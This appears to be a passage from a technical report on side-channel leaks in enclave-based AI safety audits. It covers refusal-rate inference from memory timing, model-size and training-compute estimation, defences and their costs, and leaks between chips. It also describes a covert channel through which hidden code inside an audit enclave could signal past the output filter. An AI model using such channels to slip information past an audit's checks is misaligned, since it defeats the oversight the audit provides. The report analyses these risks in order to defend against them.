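| Delays in shared memory | Same | Whether the model refused | Up to 95.5%, averaged over refusals and answers |

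The result of a safety audit may be the share of prompts that the model refuses, which a neighbour could estimate even if the enclave kept every answer secret. Suppose a model refuses 20% of 500 harmful prompts, and the neighbour classifies both refusals and answers correctly 95.5% of the time. The neighbour would count about 22.7% of the responses as refusals. Correcting for a known error rate would usually bring that estimate within 4 percentage points of the true figure.

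However, the conditions for this attack are hard to meet. It failed on about a third of new runs because the attacker couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began. Some models also write long refusals. The attack works only if the model keeps moving data to main memory. A widely used serving system that does so only in short bursts had no measurable leak.

Two cooperating programs could also use the same delays to send messages at 20 bits per second, which is more troubling for audits. The filter at an enclave's exit counts only the bits in the approved output. If hidden code inside the enclave could signal to a neighbouring program by varying its memory traffic, it could send the 7 bits that identify a model's width in less than half a second. Sending all 32 billion bits of the Cambridge prototype's model would take about 50 years. Song and colleagues demonstrated the channel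 on ordinary servers, but it is not yet known whether it works from inside an enclave.

### Clues to the model's size and design

Most research on these leaks concerns users' privacy, so it measures how well an attacker can recover prompts and answers. Less evidence exists about the model's own secrets. Gu and colleagues mention studies from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching data pass between a processor and its memory or graphics chip. Enclaves now encrypt both connections, which makes such attacks harder but may not prevent them. A history of enclave attacks on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights from patterns in encrypted data.

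The host can learn roughly how large the model is without an attack, because encryption hides a file's contents but not its length. If the developer uploads 16 gigabytes of encrypted weights, the host can infer that the model has about 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or 16 billion at one byte. The developer can hide this by adding random data until the upload is as large as the chip's memory. Padding a 16-gigabyte model to 80 gigabytes would add less than a minute to the upload at 10 gigabits per second.

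A customer or auditor who sees only the answers can try to estimate the size from the model's speed. To produce a token, the chips normally have to read every weight the model uses for it. This gives an upper limit:

weights per token ≤ chips × memory speed / (tokens per second × bytes per weight)

An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. If one answer arrives at 100 tokens per second from a single H100 and each weight takes two bytes, the model uses at most about 17 billion weights per token. If the service splits the model across eight chips and stores each weight in one byte, the limit is 268 billion. The customer usually doesn't know the number of chips or the bytes per weight. Many services also use a small model to propose several tokens, which the large model checks together. If the large model accepts three tokens each time it reads its weights, the limit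 rises to about 800 billion. The host of an enclave knows how many chips the audit uses, so its estimate would be considerably better.

Price is no more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost 40 cents per million output tokens at launch. Suppose this covers renting a chip for $2 an hour that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and each token takes two operations per weight. The 40 cents then pays for 12 minutes of computing. If the chip runs at 40% of its top speed, the model can use at most 144 billion weights per token. At 5%, which is possible when a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, the limit is 18 billion. Google also runs its own chips and could have set the price well above or below cost.

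Neither method measures the total size of a mixture-of-experts model. A developer can add many more experts without making each token much slower or more expensive, as long as the servers have enough memory.

### Estimates of training compute

Errors grow when outsiders then estimate the computing power used for training. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights used per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Suppose a rival guesses 400 billion weights and 60 trillion tokens, which gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the true numbers are 200 billion and 40 trillion, the developer used only 4.8 × 10²⁵, a third as much.

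Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power used to train the company's models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure and added that many took far fewer, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. We can't tell from these statements how large the overestimates were, because the estimates varied and 10²⁶ is only an upper limit.

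One likely reason is that outsiders saw how capable the models were and assumed that computing power had grown to match. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Developers also improve models in a second stage of training, which doesn't affect how well a model predicted text after the first, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports it, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 after the first stage, with an error of 0.876 against about 0.904. But o1 scored higher on a general index of ability, 142.5 against 137, because later training had improved it so much. A rival who judged the first stage by the final scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

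Until December, these errors gave Anthropic some protection, because a rival that overestimated the cost of a model might have thought it couldn't afford to build one. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information weakened Anthropic's competitive position. An audit that let a host time the model on a known number of chips could reveal similar information without anyone deciding to publish it.

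### Defences and what they cost

The most thorough defence against leaks from memory accesses is oblivious RAM, which shuffles the data and adds false accesses so the host can't tell what a program is looking up. It used to be very slow. When Lee and colleagues protected a tokenizer with a standard version, it took 19 times as long to run, and users waited about three times as long for the first token of an answer. Moving the tokenizer to the graphics chip, where the host can't see its memory accesses, made it more than 600 times slower.

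The OTRO system relies on the fact that a tokenizer's tables never change. It keeps several shuffled copies of them and reshuffles one while the others are in use. It also prepares the next part of a long prompt while the graphics chip processes the previous part. For long prompts, this added no measurable delay with three of the models tested. The host can still see how long the prompt is.

An audit could have used the slower version. Tripling the wait for the first token matters in a chat service, but if that wait is normally half a second, it adds only about eight minutes to a test of 500 questions, which hardly matters to an auditor.

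Chipmakers leave most of the work of preventing these leaks to software developers. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to the tokenizer attack, treats such leaks as outside its enclaves' protection and recommends constant-time algorithms, which take the same time and visit the same memory regardless of the secret data. AMD took the same view of a toolkit for finding leaks in its own enclaves, although AMD's *SNPeek* notes that its newer processors hide encrypted memory and performance counters from the host's software. Chuang and colleagues physically bypassed the protection that hides encrypted memory.

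Making each of a language model's answers take the same time requires much more computing. If answers average 500 tokens and the longest allowed is 4,000, making every answer as long as the longest takes eight times as much. Hiding the timing from someone who sees only the network takes far less, because the enclave can run the whole test, wait until an agreed hour and send one file of a fixed size. The host can still see when the chips stop working.

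For structured access, the developer can send each answer whole instead of token by token. Whisper Leak tested random padding, sending tokens in groups and adding false packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Song and colleagues found that giving two users of the same server separate memory controllers removed nearly all of the signal one could get from the other. An auditor can get the same protection by renting the whole machine, but then pays for chips it doesn't need.

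Cryptographic methods that compute on data without decrypting them could replace the enclave. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, estimate that this is 100 to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing. A ten-minute test would then take between 17 hours and 69 days. A 100-fold slowdown might be acceptable for a short test of a small model, but not for agent tasks that already take days.

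None of the software defences would stop an attack like TEE.fail, so until chipmakers change how they encrypt memory, somebody has to guard the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe two precautions that blockchain companies have begun to adopt. One checks that the enclave is in a secure data centre, and the other accepts attestations only from listed processors whose location is known. Both show where the hardware is but still rely on trusting the people who work there. A developer and auditor with more at stake could each post a guard and seal the machine before the upload. Two rival states may find it easier to agree on this arrangement than on a chip they both trust.

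### Audits spread over many chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so an audit also has to protect the connections between chips. When Gu and colleagues examined a server with eight H100s, its protected mode could use only one chip at a time. The technology has since improved, and Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, needed more memory than any single chip has.

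Encrypting the messages between chips doesn't hide their size or number. If the developer gives each chip a different group of layers, each chip passes every token's hidden vector to the next. A message of 16,384 bytes for one token suggests a width of 8,192, at two bytes per number. Carlini and colleagues paid up to $800 to recover the width of OpenAI's models, but a host that can watch the messages would get it for free. If the chips share the work within each layer, they commonly exchange results twice per layer, so 160 exchanges per token suggest 80 layers. In a mixture of experts, the messages could also show which experts handled each token, and perhaps reveal something about the text, as in the attack on sparse models. These are inferences from the usual ways of dividing a model, and none of the attacks described above tested them on an enclave.

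The developer could make all messages the same size and add dummy messages. Padding each 16,384-byte message to 32,768 bytes would hide whether the width was 8,192 or 16,384, but would double the traffic on connections that already limit the speed of large models. The developer could instead put all the chips in one sealed cabinet, so that an outside observer sees only the upload and the verdict, but whoever held the key would have the physical access that TEE.fail requires.
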